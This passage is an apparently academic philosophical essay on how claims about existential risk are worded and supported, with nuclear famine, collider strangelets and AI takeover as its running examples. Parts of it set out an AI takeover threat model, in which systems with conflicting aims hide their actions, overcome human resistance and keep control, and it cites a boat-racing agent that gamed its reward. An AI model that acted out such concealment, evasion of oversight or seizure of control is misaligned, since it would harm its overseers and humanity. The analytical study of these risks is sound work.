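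Both statements are correct because they hold different things fixed. If the teammate is free to react, the ball rolls with or without the first kick. If we hold fixed that he stands still, as he in fact did, the ball would not have rolled without that kick. Woodward's account can therefore still count the kick as a cause. People seem to imagine such alternatives routinely. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* describes a model in which people use their intuitive knowledge of, say, colliding balls to simulate what would otherwise have happened. The surer they are that the outcome would have been different, the more readily they call something a cause.

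As Virmajoki notes, no general rule determines what to hold fixed, so speakers have to specify what they are holding fixed. On the western front in the First World War, each side responded to the other's offensives and the line hardly moved. A historian may ask what an offensive achieved given the other side's response, or what it would have achieved without that response.

Someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe usually has to consider how others will react. If one company stops developing AI because it fears a catastrophe, its competitors may build the same systems a few months later. Reactions can also reduce the harm. If harvests failed across the northern hemisphere, people would slaughter livestock and eat the grain that now feeds it, so an estimate of deaths that assumes diets stay the same is too high.

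Holding the wrong thing fixed can also make a scenario inconsistent. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued in 1964 that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century without railways, partly because Americans would have developed the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention that yields cars fifty years early ought to yield railways as well. Virmajoki replies that we can stipulate that there were no railways and keep our theories as they are. That is fair for measuring what railways contributed, but Elster's objection is a good one against a forecast. For example, someone who supports claim A by assuming decades of rapid progress in what AI systems can do, and none in methods of controlling them, should explain why the causes of the first would not also produce the second.

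### Two conditionals instead of one

N and A, as usually worded, say only that something terrible would follow from the antecedent. A person who has to do something about it needs to know more. One proposal is that a useful risk claim should contain two conditionals:

- **Harm conditional:** If the antecedent held, the catastrophe would follow, or would be likely.
- **Prevention conditional:** If the antecedent held and somebody made a stated intervention, the catastrophe would not follow, or would be less likely.

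The intervention may instead prevent the antecedent, which here is nuclear war. Saying "no nuclear war, no nuclear famine" isn't enough, because it is true by definition and nobody can carry out "no nuclear war" as an instruction. The speaker has to name an action that somebody could take to prevent the war.

To find candidates for N, we can go through its steps.

| Step | What it assumes | What could stop it |
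|---|---|---|
| The war sets many cities on fire. | Commanders aim at cities or at targets inside them. | Commanders spare the cities. |
| Soot rises into the upper atmosphere. | The fires are intense, and rain does not remove most of the smoke. | Wet weather, or cities that burn badly. |
| The ground cools and harvests fail. | Farmers plant much the same crops in the same places. | Hardier crops, or food that grows without sunlight. |
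| Most people starve. | Countries have little food in reserve and share little of it. | Large reserves, and agreements to keep trading. |

The harm conditional might then be: "If several hundred cities burned in a nuclear war, and countries had no more food in reserve than they have today, most of humanity would starve." A prevention conditional could be: "If the same war came after governments had built up large food reserves and agreed on how to share them, far fewer people would starve." Another could concern the choice of targets, and it would be open to different objections. An agronomist can estimate how long a food reserve would last without knowing how generals think, but someone has to judge whether governments would keep an agreement to share once their own people were hungry.

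The antecedent of Claim A needs careful wording. If "more capable than people" means "able to defeat humanity in any contest", then A comes close to meaning that systems which could take control would take control. The harm conditional is then easy to accept, and the whole dispute is about whether anyone will build such systems. A better version describes the systems without assuming the result: "If developers built AI systems that planned, did research and persuaded people better than any human group, if those systems had aims that conflict with ours, and if people gave them wide access to computers and money, they would take control and keep it."

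The systems would have to act on their aims over a long period, and either hide what they were doing or overcome people who tried to stop them, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. They would then have to stay in charge. This last step is often omitted, but a takeover that people later reversed would not be an existential catastrophe.

Prevention conditionals for A could concern any of these steps. Developers might test for conflicting aims before release, limit what the systems can reach, or stop building them. "If one company stopped, the catastrophe would be less likely" is doubtful because another company might build the systems instead, like the backup kicker. "If every company able to build such systems stopped" is much more plausible but much harder to bring about. Making sure that the systems' aims don't conflict with ours would remove the danger most directly, but researchers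 don't agree on how to do that reliably. Prevention is better understood for N, since people have known how to store grain for thousands of years.

A risk claim can be true, and can be a prediction, without a prevention conditional. Astronomers expect the brightening sun to make the Earth uninhabitable in the distant future, and their prediction would be just as good if no one could prevent this.

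A doctor who identifies a new fatal disease should report it before she has found a treatment, so that others can start looking for one. It is more reasonable to ask her which step in the disease a treatment would have to interrupt than to ask for the treatment itself. Likewise, proponents of A can say where a remedy would have to work even if they don't have one.

With that concession, the requirement is a good one, and not only for practical reasons. Virmajoki, following Woodward, holds that an explanation has to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who thinks that soot would cause the famine must also think that the same war without the soot would not cause it, at least not in the same way. If they can't say what would change the outcome, they probably don't understand how it would come about.

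But a prevention conditional gives no support to the harm conditional. Claim C's prevention conditional is certainly true, since a collider that nobody switches on will not destroy the Earth, but this is no evidence that a working collider would. A true prevention conditional also does not show that the intervention is wise, because real policies are less precise than Woodward's interventions and can have other effects. For example, abolishing nuclear weapons would prevent a nuclear famine, but it might make large conventional wars more likely.

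### "If it happens" and "if it were to happen"

Philosophers compare two sentences about the murder of President Kennedy. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is true only if a second assassin was waiting. We use the first to say what we should conclude if we learn that Oswald was innocent, and the second to say what would have happened if events had gone differently.

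There is a corresponding choice when probabilities come in. To condition on an event A is to suppose that we learn A has happened, discard every possibility in which it hasn't, and scale up the rest:

$$p(E \mid A) = \frac{p(E \text{ and } A)}{p(A)}$$

To *image* on A is to go through the possibilities one at a time and consider what would happen in each if A were brought about there. If $c_w(E)$ is the chance that E would happen if A were brought about in possibility $w$, then:

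$$p_A(E) = \sum_w p(w)\, c_w(E)$$

Greaves compares the two to define existential catastrophe. On one of her candidate definitions, an event counts as a catastrophe if conditioning on it removes a large part of the expected value of humanity's future. She tests this definition on a case she calls Secret lock-in. A totalitarian regime has taken over the world, and people still hope to overthrow it. Only the regime's inner circle knows that AI has made the regime permanent. Now suppose the public finds out.

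Suppose people think there is a 10 per cent chance that the regime is permanent. They expect a 50 per cent chance of finding compelling evidence of permanence if it is, and a 1 per cent chance if it isn't. Conditioning on the discovery raises the chance of permanence to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.009), or about 85 per cent. By that definition the discovery may itself count as an existential catastrophe. This seems wrong, since the catastrophe was the takeover and the discovery only informed people of it. Imaging leaves the figure at 10 per cent, because finding evidence of a lock-in does not cause one. Greaves prefers imaging for this reason, though she does not claim that the argument is conclusive, and she grants that counting the discovery as a catastrophe would probably not lead anyone to spend money badly.

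The choice matters more for prevention. Suppose, in an invented example, that governments are considering a ban on advanced AI and there is a 20 per cent chance that such systems are hard to control. If they are, the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent without a ban and 20 per cent with one. If they are easy to control, the chance is 2 per cent without a ban and 1 per cent with one. Governments would notice warning signs, so the probability that they impose the ban is 80 per cent if the systems are hard to control and 5 per cent if they are easy to control.

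| | Chance of catastrophe with a ban | Chance of catastrophe without a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning ("if there is a ban") | 16% | 4% |
| Imaging ("if there were a ban") | 5% | 12% |

The ban reduces the danger whether or not the systems are hard to control, and imaging reflects that. Conditioning makes the ban look disastrous because learning of a ban raises the probability that the systems are hard to control from 20 to 80 per cent. Similarly, the presence of many fire engines is evidence of a bad fire, but sending them reduces the damage. A prevention conditional should therefore be read in the "if there were" sense.

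A conditional about harm can be read in two ways, and either is acceptable if the speaker says which is meant. The probability of famine *if a nuclear war happens* takes account of what we would learn from the war happening, perhaps that governments had become too hostile to share grain. The probability *if one were to happen* takes the world as we now believe it to be and adds a war. The first is the conditional probability, which we multiply by the chance of war to estimate the total risk. We need the second to work out how much of the danger is due to the war.

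### When "if" turns into "when"

A carefully worded conditional can still mislead if people forget its "if" clause. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) made this complaint about the ethics of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. He described arguments that begin with a merely possible technology and end with a consequence that calls for attention now. Along the way, the possibility comes to be treated as inevitable, and "an imagined future overwhelms the present". He called this foreshortening the conditional.

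His clearest example concerns life extension. He did not object to the statement that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would face the question of whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. But some enthusiasts concluded from this that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice to murder. They dropped the "if" and so left out the question of whether the research could succeed.

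One of the ways Nordmann found that writers make this move is by extending a curve. The minutes of a workshop on brain–machine interfaces reported that paralysed patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, a few years later, and projected that at that rate patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that steering a device by concentrating is not an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so there was no trend to extend. The forecast was too optimistic, though less absurd than he implied. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. Those devices decoded attempts to speak rather than thoughts, which partly supports Nordmann's objection.

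Another way is to shift the burden of proof. Bostrom had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence rests on a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann compared this to creationists demanding equal treatment because evolutionary biologists cannot offer absolute proof. The comparison is unfair, because Bostrom did not need to show that the two outcomes were equally likely to say that neither should be taken for granted. But Nordmann is right that failing to rule something out is a very weak reason to plan for it. He also stressed that much of what the laws of physics allow is beyond what people can build.

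He drew three conclusions. First, foresight that depends on credulity does not deserve to be taken seriously. Second, ethical concern is scarce, and people should not direct it at futures that are not credible while real technologies go unexamined. Third, some of the questions make no sense, because we cannot imagine ourselves as fundamentally different beings and then judge whether we would be better off. The third conclusion is about plans to transform human nature and has little bearing on N or A, because we can easily understand what it would be to starve or to lose control of our own affairs.

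As a contrast, Nordmann offered the statement that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues. People responded by asking whether the trend was real and what could stop it, rather than by working out an ethics for life under water. Both questions are about the present, and Nordmann thought conditionals about the future should be used to raise such questions. The two conditionals above require something close to this.

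In 2008 the philosopher Rebecca Roache replied that focusing on how speculative a scenario is distracts from the ethical questions. She argued that if ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, scientists would have no guidance while there was still time to change course, and some of the most important ethical questions would go unasked. How much attention an outcome deserves depends on how good or bad it would be as well as how likely it is, so a sufficiently bad outcome can be worth preparing for even if it is very improbable. This is a good reason for ethicists not to ignore remote possibilities, but it doesn't justify presenting them as likely, since Roache's argument requires an honest estimate of the likelihood.

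Armin Grunwald, a philosopher who works on technology assessment, took a middle course in 2010. He thought that philosophers could usefully study speculative visions, which he called "explorative philosophy", as long as they didn't claim to settle practical questions in advance. They could examine what a vision means, what it assumes and how much knowledge supports it, and leave detailed moral verdicts until the technology is better understood. This approach suits a vision that may take fifty years to arrive, or never arrive. It is harder to apply if a better understanding will come too late, as proponents of claim A fear.

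Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, adds that Nordmann had too narrow an idea of why people talk about the future. Nordmann took anticipation to be preparation based on knowledge of what may come. Urueña distinguishes trying to predict the future from planning, exploring alternatives, and scrutinising other people's visions. Scrutinising those visions is a remedy for foreshortening, and Nordmann himself recommended something like it.

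The quickest way to detect foreshortening is to assign a probability to the antecedent. Suppose the antecedent of A has a 10 per cent chance of coming true, and the catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance if it does. The risk by this route is then 5 per cent. A speaker who argues as though it were 50 per cent has ignored the condition. Critics can make the opposite mistake of treating the antecedent's low probability as a refutation of the conditional.

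### Warnings that change what they predict

The discussion so far has left out the effect that stating a conditional can have on events. In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that a public prediction can change what happens. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would become more concentrated while the masses grew poorer. Socialists who spread this prediction helped persuade workers to organise, which slowed the process.

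Merton later used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for the opposite case, such as a false rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, which leads depositors to empty it. He called a prediction that prevents its own fulfilment a "suicidal prophecy", though "self-defeating" is now the more common word. He thought predictions could affect their own outcomes only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. But in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, so a predicted asteroid impact might now be self-defeating too.

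Many claims about existential risk are meant to prompt action that makes them false, as forecasts of severe damage to the ozone layer largely did. This creates a problem for anyone who wants to publish a single honest probability. Suppose a disaster has a 40 per cent chance if people do nothing and a 5 per cent chance if they act, and they will act only if a forecaster announces a figure of 20 per cent or more. If she announces a figure in that range, people will act and the true chance will be 5 per cent. If she announces a lower figure, they will do nothing and it will be 40 per cent, so no figure she could announce would be correct.

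The difficulty depends on the sudden jump at 20 per cent. If the danger fell steadily from 40 to 5 per cent as the announced figure rose from 0 to 100, an announcement of about 30 per cent would be correct, because the danger after people reacted to it would also be about 30 per cent. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved a general result of this kind in 1954. But to find the right figure, the forecaster would have to know how the public will react, which is often harder to predict than the disaster.

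A forecaster whose warning may change what people do can announce both conditionals: "40 per cent if we do nothing, and 5 per cent if we act." This forecast remains correct however people respond.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that modern technology had made the effects of human action so large and long-lasting that older ethics was no longer adequate. He recommended a "heuristics of fear". He thought people see most clearly what they value when they imagine losing it, so they have a duty to picture the distant effects of what they do and to let the picture affect them. When the stakes are high enough, he argued, they should give prophecies of doom priority over prophecies of bliss.

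Jonas also saw that successful warnings look foolish afterwards. He thought it would be very unjust to mock a prophet of doom because things didn't turn out so badly, since the prophet speaks in order to prevent the doom. That is fair if the warning prevented the disaster, but a prophet who was simply wrong could use the same defense, unless he said beforehand what would avert the disaster and people then did it. Fear is also a poor guide when there is something to fear on both sides, for instance if one prophet warns of catastrophe from building powerful AI and another warns of an engineered plague that only powerful AI could stop.

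The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy took Jonas's thought much further in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002; roughly, "for an enlightened doomsaying"). He thought the main obstacle is that people know a catastrophe is coming but do not believe what they know. The catastrophe seems impossible until it happens, and afterwards it seems to have been inevitable. In his view, a conditional warning doesn't help because it presents the catastrophe as one of many possible outcomes, and people find it easy to suppose that a different one will occur.

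He therefore proposed that people think of the future as fixed. They should imagine themselves after the catastrophe, treat it as their fate, and decide what to do now with that in mind. He liked a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders in which Noah, whose warnings nobody heeds, appears in public dressed in mourning. When people ask who has died, he tells them that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to his door to offer help building the ark, so that the prophecy may become false.

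Dupuy recognised that if the fated catastrophe frightens people into preventing it, it was never their fate. He compared this to nuclear deterrence, where a threat that works perfectly is never carried out and may therefore stop being believable. His solution was an image of the future repellent and credible enough to make people take the steps that would prevent it, barring an accident. Because an accident always remains possible, so does the catastrophe, and people stay on guard.

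Nobody can consistently believe both that the catastrophe will happen whatever we do and that we can prevent it. It is consistent to believe that the catastrophe will happen but wouldn't if we acted, just as a man can say he will miss his train although he would catch it if he ran. But once he decides to run, he has no reason to go on believing that he will miss it. In the same way, people who expect a warning to work can't also believe that the catastrophe is certain. Adding the accident makes Dupuy's position coherent but removes the fate, because the catastrophe becomes an ordinary risk that people can make much less likely but never quite rule out. The carpenter in the parable seems to have understood it that way, since he came to make the prophecy false.

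Dupuy's case looks weak even if one defends fate as a useful pretence, like setting a watch five minutes fast, because the defence then depends on how believing in fate affects people's behaviour. People wear seat belts without believing that they are bound to crash. Someone who really thinks the end is certain may give up, or decide to enjoy the time left.

A plain "unless we act" can therefore serve the same logical purpose as Dupuy's fate, and it stays true if the warning succeeds. But as Dupuy points out, each listener can assume that somebody else will act, and then nobody does. The remedy is to make the clause more specific. If the clause is "unless the nine governments with nuclear weapons stop aiming them at cities," those governments will find it harder to leave the job to somebody else.

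## Showing that the catastrophe is possible

Every claim that something may cause a catastrophe assumes that the catastrophe can happen. That assumption needs support, though people tend to treat it as too modest to need any. An engineer who says "the tank could leak" after finding rust in the steel has evidence about the tank. A visitor who knows nothing about tanks might say the same thing only because he can't rule out a leak.

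### Four meanings of "possible"

Something is *logically* possible if it involves no contradiction. A city on the Sun is logically possible, but a square circle is not. Something is *physically* possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature. It is *epistemically* possible if what we know does not rule it out, so the same event can be epistemically possible for one person and not for another. It is *objectively* possible if the world allows it, regardless of what anyone knows. Physical possibility is a weak kind of objective possibility, because it depends on the laws of nature but not on particular circumstances. The laws of nature allow water to freeze, but the water in a heated swimming pool can't freeze tonight.

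The philosophers Ylwa Sjölin Wirling and Till Grüne-Yanoff argue that their colleagues know the difference between epistemic and objective possibility but often fail to apply it, so they end up arguing about different things. Something can be possible in one sense but not the other. Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which was epistemically possible for them but physically impossible. A nuclear war in October 1962 was objectively possible, as far as historians can tell, but it is not epistemically possible for us because we know it didn't happen.

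The two also need different support. We can show that an outcome is epistemically possible by going through what we know and finding that nothing excludes it. To show that it is objectively possible, we need to know something about the world, such as a mechanism that would bring it about or a similar case that has already occurred.

The following argument against particle colliders fails because it confuses the two:

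1. For all anyone knows, dangerous strangelets can exist.
2. So a collider could make one and destroy the Earth.
3. So every run of a collider has some chance of destroying the Earth.
4. If people take a small chance often enough, the bad outcome becomes almost certain.
5. So if physicists keep running colliders, they will almost certainly destroy the Earth.

Step 2 follows from step 1 only if "could" means that we can't rule it out. Step 3 needs "could" to mean that the machine really has a chance of doing it each time. Suppose a physicist thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that dangerous strangelets can exist, and that if they can, the first run will make one. A thousand runs are then no riskier than one, because the first run settles the matter. If each run instead had its own independent 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the risk over a thousand runs would be

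$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

People make the same mistake when they offer reassurance. A critic of claim A might say that nobody knows how an AI system could seize control, so it can't. This draws a conclusion about the world from a premise about our knowledge.

### Betz's dilemma

In *What's the worst case?*, the philosopher Gregor Betz (2010) starts from Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. In his view, nobody can reliably assign probabilities to the future of some systems, including the global climate. Scientists can still make "possibilistic" predictions, which are predictions about what could happen, without probabilities, and they can try to identify the worst case. But they then need a way to justify the claim that an outcome is possible.

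The year before, Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*, had named two rules they might follow. ("Modal" here means "concerning possibility".)

- **Modal inductivism:** A scenario counts as possible only once somebody has shown that it is consistent with what we know.
- **Modal falsificationism:** A scenario counts as possible until somebody shows that it contradicts what we know.

The rules disagree only about scenarios that nobody has either refuted or shown to be consistent with what we know. There are many of these, because consistency is hard to show. For example, two specialists may each know half of what rules out a scenario and never tell each other.

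| Scenario | Possible only once shown | Possible until refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Claim C, before anyone thought of cosmic rays | Excluded. Nobody had shown that the dangerous matter is consistent with known physics. | Admitted. |
| Claim C, given the cosmic-ray argument | Excluded. | Excluded if the argument is sound. A critic who finds a relevant difference between cosmic rays and colliders can bring it back. |
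| Claim A | Excluded for now. Nobody has shown that the whole sequence, including permanent control, is consistent with what we know. | Admitted. |
| AI systems more capable than people would reliably become kind without any effort by their developers | Excluded. | Admitted. |

Modal inductivism is too strict to be the only rule. It would leave out many dangers just because they are new, and a government that followed it would hear about them only after somebody had done a lot of work to show they were possible. Modal falsificationism is too lax, since anyone can invent collider disasters much faster than physicists can refute them. As the last row shows, modal falsificationism also admits comforting stories as easily as frightening ones.

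Betz proposed to escape the dilemma by distinguishing several kinds of possibility. He thought scientists should say whether a scenario has been shown to be consistent with what we know, has been refuted, or has only been stated. We can say only that a scenario of the last kind may be possible. He also thought that in some fields computer simulations might be more useful for inventing scenarios than for proving anything about them.

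On this scheme, physicists have refuted C or come close to it. They later extended the cosmic-ray argument to dense stars to answer objections. A as a whole is merely stated, but people have shown that some of its parts are possible. In 2016, for instance, OpenAI researchers described a program trained to play a boat-racing game that learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. This shows that a system can pursue something its developers didn't intend, but it is far from showing that one could permanently take control from humanity.

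Someone still has to decide how seriously to take scenarios that have been stated but not shown to be possible, and Betz acknowledged that his scheme creates problems for the standard rules of rational choice. But it is better to make that decision openly than to settle it by choosing a definition of "possible".

Defining possibility as consistency with what we know also implies that the less we know about a subject, the more is possible. Betz was inclined to accept this odd result. Since we know little about the AI systems of the distant future, almost any story about them would count as possible, and so would its opposite.

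### What a climate model can show

Philosophers have debated this at length for climate models. The debate matters for N because the expected cooling comes from such models. All these models contain assumptions that their builders know to be false. For example, the calculations that Sagan and his colleagues published in 1983 treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds to carry heat from the oceans to the land.

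If everything in a model were consistent with what we know, its results would be too. But if a model contains a known falsehood, its results may or may not describe something possible. For example, a walker can use a street map that leaves out the hills to work out roughly how far he has to go, but not whether he can manage the walk with a pram.

Betz tried to get around this with the idea of a credible world, borrowed from the economist Robert Sugden. A credible world is an invented world that could be real. A *perfect* credible world has a description consistent with everything we know. A climate model cannot be one because some of its assumptions are false, but it might be an *imperfect* credible world, meaning that its results of a certain kind are still consistent with everything we know. For example, a model might meet this standard for temperature but not for extreme storms.

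Showing that a model qualifies takes a lot of argument. In an example about regional rainfall, Betz had to assume, among other things, that the model correctly represented the past causes of rainfall and that future causes may resemble them. He also had to assume that the model's assumptions about the sun, greenhouse gases and flows of fresh water were possible together as well as separately. Betz doubted that anyone could complete such an argument for a real model.

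In *Epistemic possibilities in climate science*, the philosopher Joel Katzav (2023) thinks this standard is too high, and he tests it against a dispute about Antarctic ice. Floating ice shelves help hold back the ice on land. If a shelf disappears, it may expose a tall ice cliff, which could collapse and expose another cliff behind it, and so on. In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard simulated this process and concluded that Antarctica could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100. Estimates that left out the process had gone no higher than 0.45 metres. DeConto and Pollard explicitly said that their results were possible behaviour, not predictions.

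Three years later, Clerc and colleagues questioned one of the assumptions. Earlier researchers had concluded that ice cliffs taller than about 90 metres collapse, but they had studied cliffs that were already exposed. Clerc and colleagues estimated from the break-up of the Larsen B ice shelf that a shelf takes days or weeks to disappear. In their model, only cliffs taller than about 540 metres collapse when they lose the shelf's support that slowly.

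Katzav thinks the usual definitions of epistemic possibility can't explain this exchange. If "possible" meant only "not known to be false", DeConto and Pollard would have had nothing to prove, since nobody had ruled out a metre before they ran their model. The criticism would also have been irrelevant, because it didn't rule out a metre either. If any evidence were enough, their model would have settled the question at once, but other researchers took their evidence seriously and still left the question open. If they had to show consistency with everything we know, as Betz requires, they couldn't have succeeded, because computers can't yet work out all the consequences of what scientists know about how ice, ocean and air interact.

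By his own definition, a statement is epistemically possible if nobody knows it to be false and it fits what we know, at least roughly, about how its subject basically works. That includes what we know about both the circumstances and the laws or mechanisms involved. So to show that an outcome is possible, we have to show how something like the mechanisms we know about could produce it.

N fits this definition fairly well, because smoke, sunlight and crops are familiar. C fits it badly, because the dangerous kind of strangelet is a guess about matter, not approximate knowledge of it. Whether A fits depends largely on whether today's AI systems approximate the ones it describes closely enough, and Katzav gives no general test for that.

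A defender of the simpler definition could say that the ice researchers were really arguing about whether the metre was worth taking seriously. Katzav replies that they explicitly disputed whether the cliffs could collapse at all. Even so, how scientists use a word is weak evidence about how they ought to use it. In a later paper, *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, Katzav therefore set out what a good definition has to do. Scientists must be able to apply it in practice, it should admit only outcomes that overlap with what the climate really has the potential to do, and it must avoid the problems that make probabilities unreliable.

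### Dethier's objections

Dethier (2023) argues in *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models* that we can often learn more from models than just what could happen. All scientific models contain falsehoods, but astronomers can treat planets as points with no size and still calculate their speeds correctly. Climate models from as early as the 1970s have also predicted quite well how much the Earth would warm for a given increase in greenhouse gases.

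He adds that a consistent possibilist would have to give up results that hardly any climate scientist doubts. To find out what caused the warming so far, researchers compare measured temperatures with the pattern, or "fingerprint", that each possible cause would leave. Greenhouse gases, for instance, warm the lower atmosphere and cool the upper atmosphere. In simplified form:

$$Y = \sum_i \beta_i X_i + v$$

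Here *Y* is the observed change, each *X* is the fingerprint of one cause, each *β* is the share due to that cause, and *v* is natural variation. If *β* for greenhouse gases were 0.95, those gases would have caused 95 per cent of the warming. But the fingerprints usually come from climate models. If models only showed what is possible, these studies could only show that people *may* have warmed the planet.

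Dethier also points out that a small set of models will probably miss the extremes. Even if the models were like random draws from the true range of outcomes, researchers would need 14 of them for an even chance of seeing a result with a 5 per cent probability. By the same arithmetic, they would need 69 for a result with a 1 per cent probability. He takes this to favour using probabilities, because a scientist who uses them can correct for the missing extremes, while a possibilist can say nothing about outcomes that no model produced.

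Katzav answers that his argument was always about more than the falsehoods in models. When a model succeeds in one respect, scientists usually can't tell what that implies about its accuracy in another, because the models are their main means of finding out. His example is the system of Atlantic currents that carries warm water north. In models from about 2010, the system would collapse this century only if researchers added about ten times the best estimate of the fresh water that caused past collapses. The same models reproduced the rise in average temperature during the twentieth century, but that success didn't help scientists judge whether the currents would collapse.

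Dethier and Katzav disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Dethier allows that a possibilist reading may be best in some cases, and Katzav recommends it "typically" for complex models, not always. Katzav's recommendation seems to fit much of N, because scientists have decades of warming to check their models against but have never observed the smoke from several hundred burning cities. Volcanic eruptions and large forest fires test only parts of the calculation. Dethier's arithmetic is still a useful warning to anyone who feels reassured because none of twenty models produced a catastrophe.

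### What the evidence positively allows

Katzav's definition requires a connection with known mechanisms, whereas the philosopher of science John Norton (2022), in *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists*, requires evidence. As an empiricist, he holds that we can learn facts about the world only from experience, including facts about what is possible. In his view, an outcome is *empirically* possible if our evidence gives it some positive support. Being consistent with the evidence is not enough, because the evidence may be irrelevant to the outcome. For example, a record of coin tosses is consistent with the existence of dragons but doesn't make them empirically possible.

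Support comes in degrees, so empirical possibility does too. Norton gives the example of two stars in the same part of a galaxy having almost exactly the same mass. What we know about how stars form gives this some support, and the support grows as we consider a larger part of the galaxy. He allows people to set a threshold below which an outcome no longer counts as possible, but he regards any particular threshold as arbitrary. With a threshold of 0.001, for example, getting no heads in ten tosses of a fair coin would count as impossible, since its probability is 1 in 1,024. That threshold is unsuitable for existential risks, because human extinction would count as impossible even if it had a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening. It is much better to report how strong the support is.

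The approach separates C from A more clearly than "possible until refuted" does. C has almost no positive support, and the cosmic rays are evidence against it. A has some support from systems that pursue unintended aims, and a little from the comparison between humans and other species, although people disagree about how much. But a danger may lack support because nobody has looked for evidence of it. On Norton's definitions, evidence that has no bearing on a scenario doesn't make it possible or show that it can't happen.

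Gyenis (2025), in *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility*, largely agrees with Norton but corrects his account of physical possibility. Norton treated it as a form of empirical possibility, but philosophers usually take it to mean consistency with the laws of a theory. By that standard, most physical theories allow an empty universe. Yet no evidence could support the claim that the universe is empty, because the evidence would itself be something in the universe.

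His other examples show how little it means for something to be consistent with physical laws. Quantum mechanics gives an extremely small but nonzero probability that a woman asleep beside her partner will be levitating above the bed two seconds later. General relativity is consistent with universes in which people can travel into their own past. Strictly speaking, general relativity also contradicts the standard theory of particle physics, so nothing is consistent with both. Anyone who says that a catastrophe is "physically possible" therefore has to say according to which theory.

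Gyenis suggests *conditional inductive possibility*, which extends Norton's idea to suppositions that may be false. We need this for N and A because neither antecedent has come true. For N, we suppose that several hundred cities are burning, add what we know about smoke and farming, and ask how strongly this supports the conclusion that a famine would follow. The partner's levitation fails this kind of test because what the man knows about her overwhelmingly supports her staying asleep.

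### What people can and can't imagine

Imagination is an unreliable test of whether something is possible, though people often use it. They can fail to imagine things that are possible and can easily imagine things that are not. When chemists introduced CFCs as safe refrigerants around 1930, nobody imagined that the gases would damage the ozone layer, which scientists first proposed in 1974. Inventors have also drawn detailed plans for wheels that turn for ever, which are easy to imagine if one forgets about friction. A novelist can likewise describe an AI takeover without noticing the step at which it would fail.

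Virmajoki (2022), in *Limits of conceivability in the study of the future*, draws on three debates in the philosophy of science to argue that some limits on our ability to conceive of possible futures are deeper than a lack of effort or creativity.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford observed in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported as well as the one they accepted. The evidence that persuaded people of Aristotle's account of motion supported Newton's equally well, but nobody had thought of Newton's yet. Stanford concluded that we are probably missing alternatives to today's theories too. Stathis Psillos objected that modern theories have passed much harder tests, which leave less room for rivals. Stanford replied that today's scientists may be even worse than their predecessors at finding radical alternatives, because funding and careers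 depend on staying close to accepted ideas.

If Stanford is right, reasoning by elimination about the future is dangerous. A developer might list the ways an AI system could escape control, block each of them, and conclude that the system is safe, but this follows only if the list is complete. Pessimists face the same problem when they list every method of control they can think of, find that none would work, and conclude that control is impossible.

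Luca Tambolo pointed out a different limit in 2020. Historians who imagine how science might have gone differently tend to end up with much the same science we have, because they have to judge each step by what they know about the world, and that knowledge comes from actual science. If Robert Millikan hadn't measured the charge of the electron, somebody else would have, because all electrons are alike. It is much less clear that somebody else would have started a war in 1939 without Hitler in power. Virmajoki adds that our scenarios of the future depend on the same beliefs about what can vary. Writing more scenarios therefore doesn't free us from those beliefs.

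The third debate is about a demand known as "put up or shut up". Some philosophers think that science could have been just as successful with fundamentally different theories. Their opponents tell them to produce such a science or drop the claim. The closest example is David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, which makes exactly the same predictions as the standard version. But opponents can reply that one of the two will eventually win, and Léna Soler noted that they can say this whatever anyone produces. She also noted that scientists rarely pay to develop two rival theories at once, which may be why so few rivals exist.

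Virmajoki concludes that there may be possible futures nobody can conceive, and futures people can conceive but can't show to be possible. He doesn't think this is a reason to stop looking for alternatives to the present. But it also isn't a reason to believe in any particular alternative, since the fact that we haven't thought of everything supports every unknown danger and every unknown rescue equally.

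The demand to demonstrate a danger or stop warning about it is especially unreasonable for existential risks. If a critic will accept only an actual AI takeover as proof that one is possible, the proof will come too late to be useful. Critics can more fairly ask proponents of A to show, in settings where people can safely check, that each step can happen, and to explain why the steps could all happen together.

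## Connecting the claim to history when there is no precedent

The easiest way to show that something can happen is to point to a time when it did. Nobody can do this for the whole of N, C or A, so their defenders need some other connection with the past. Some theorists of history doubt that such a connection exists.

### Simon's objection

Simon argues in *History in Times of Unprecedented Change* (2019) that Western societies have pictured the future differently since the Second World War. Enlightenment and nineteenth-century thinkers expected a better future to develop gradually out of the past. Nuclear war, runaway climate change or a machine far more intelligent than people would instead be a single event, after which humanity would lose control of its own condition. Simon calls such prospects "unprecedented change" because people do not picture them as growing out of anything earlier.

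Simon (2018), in *(The Impossibility of) Acting Upon a Story That We Can Believe*, explains why historical narrative can't support these prospects. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A historical narrative needs a central subject, such as a nation or humanity, that stays recognisably the same while its condition changes.
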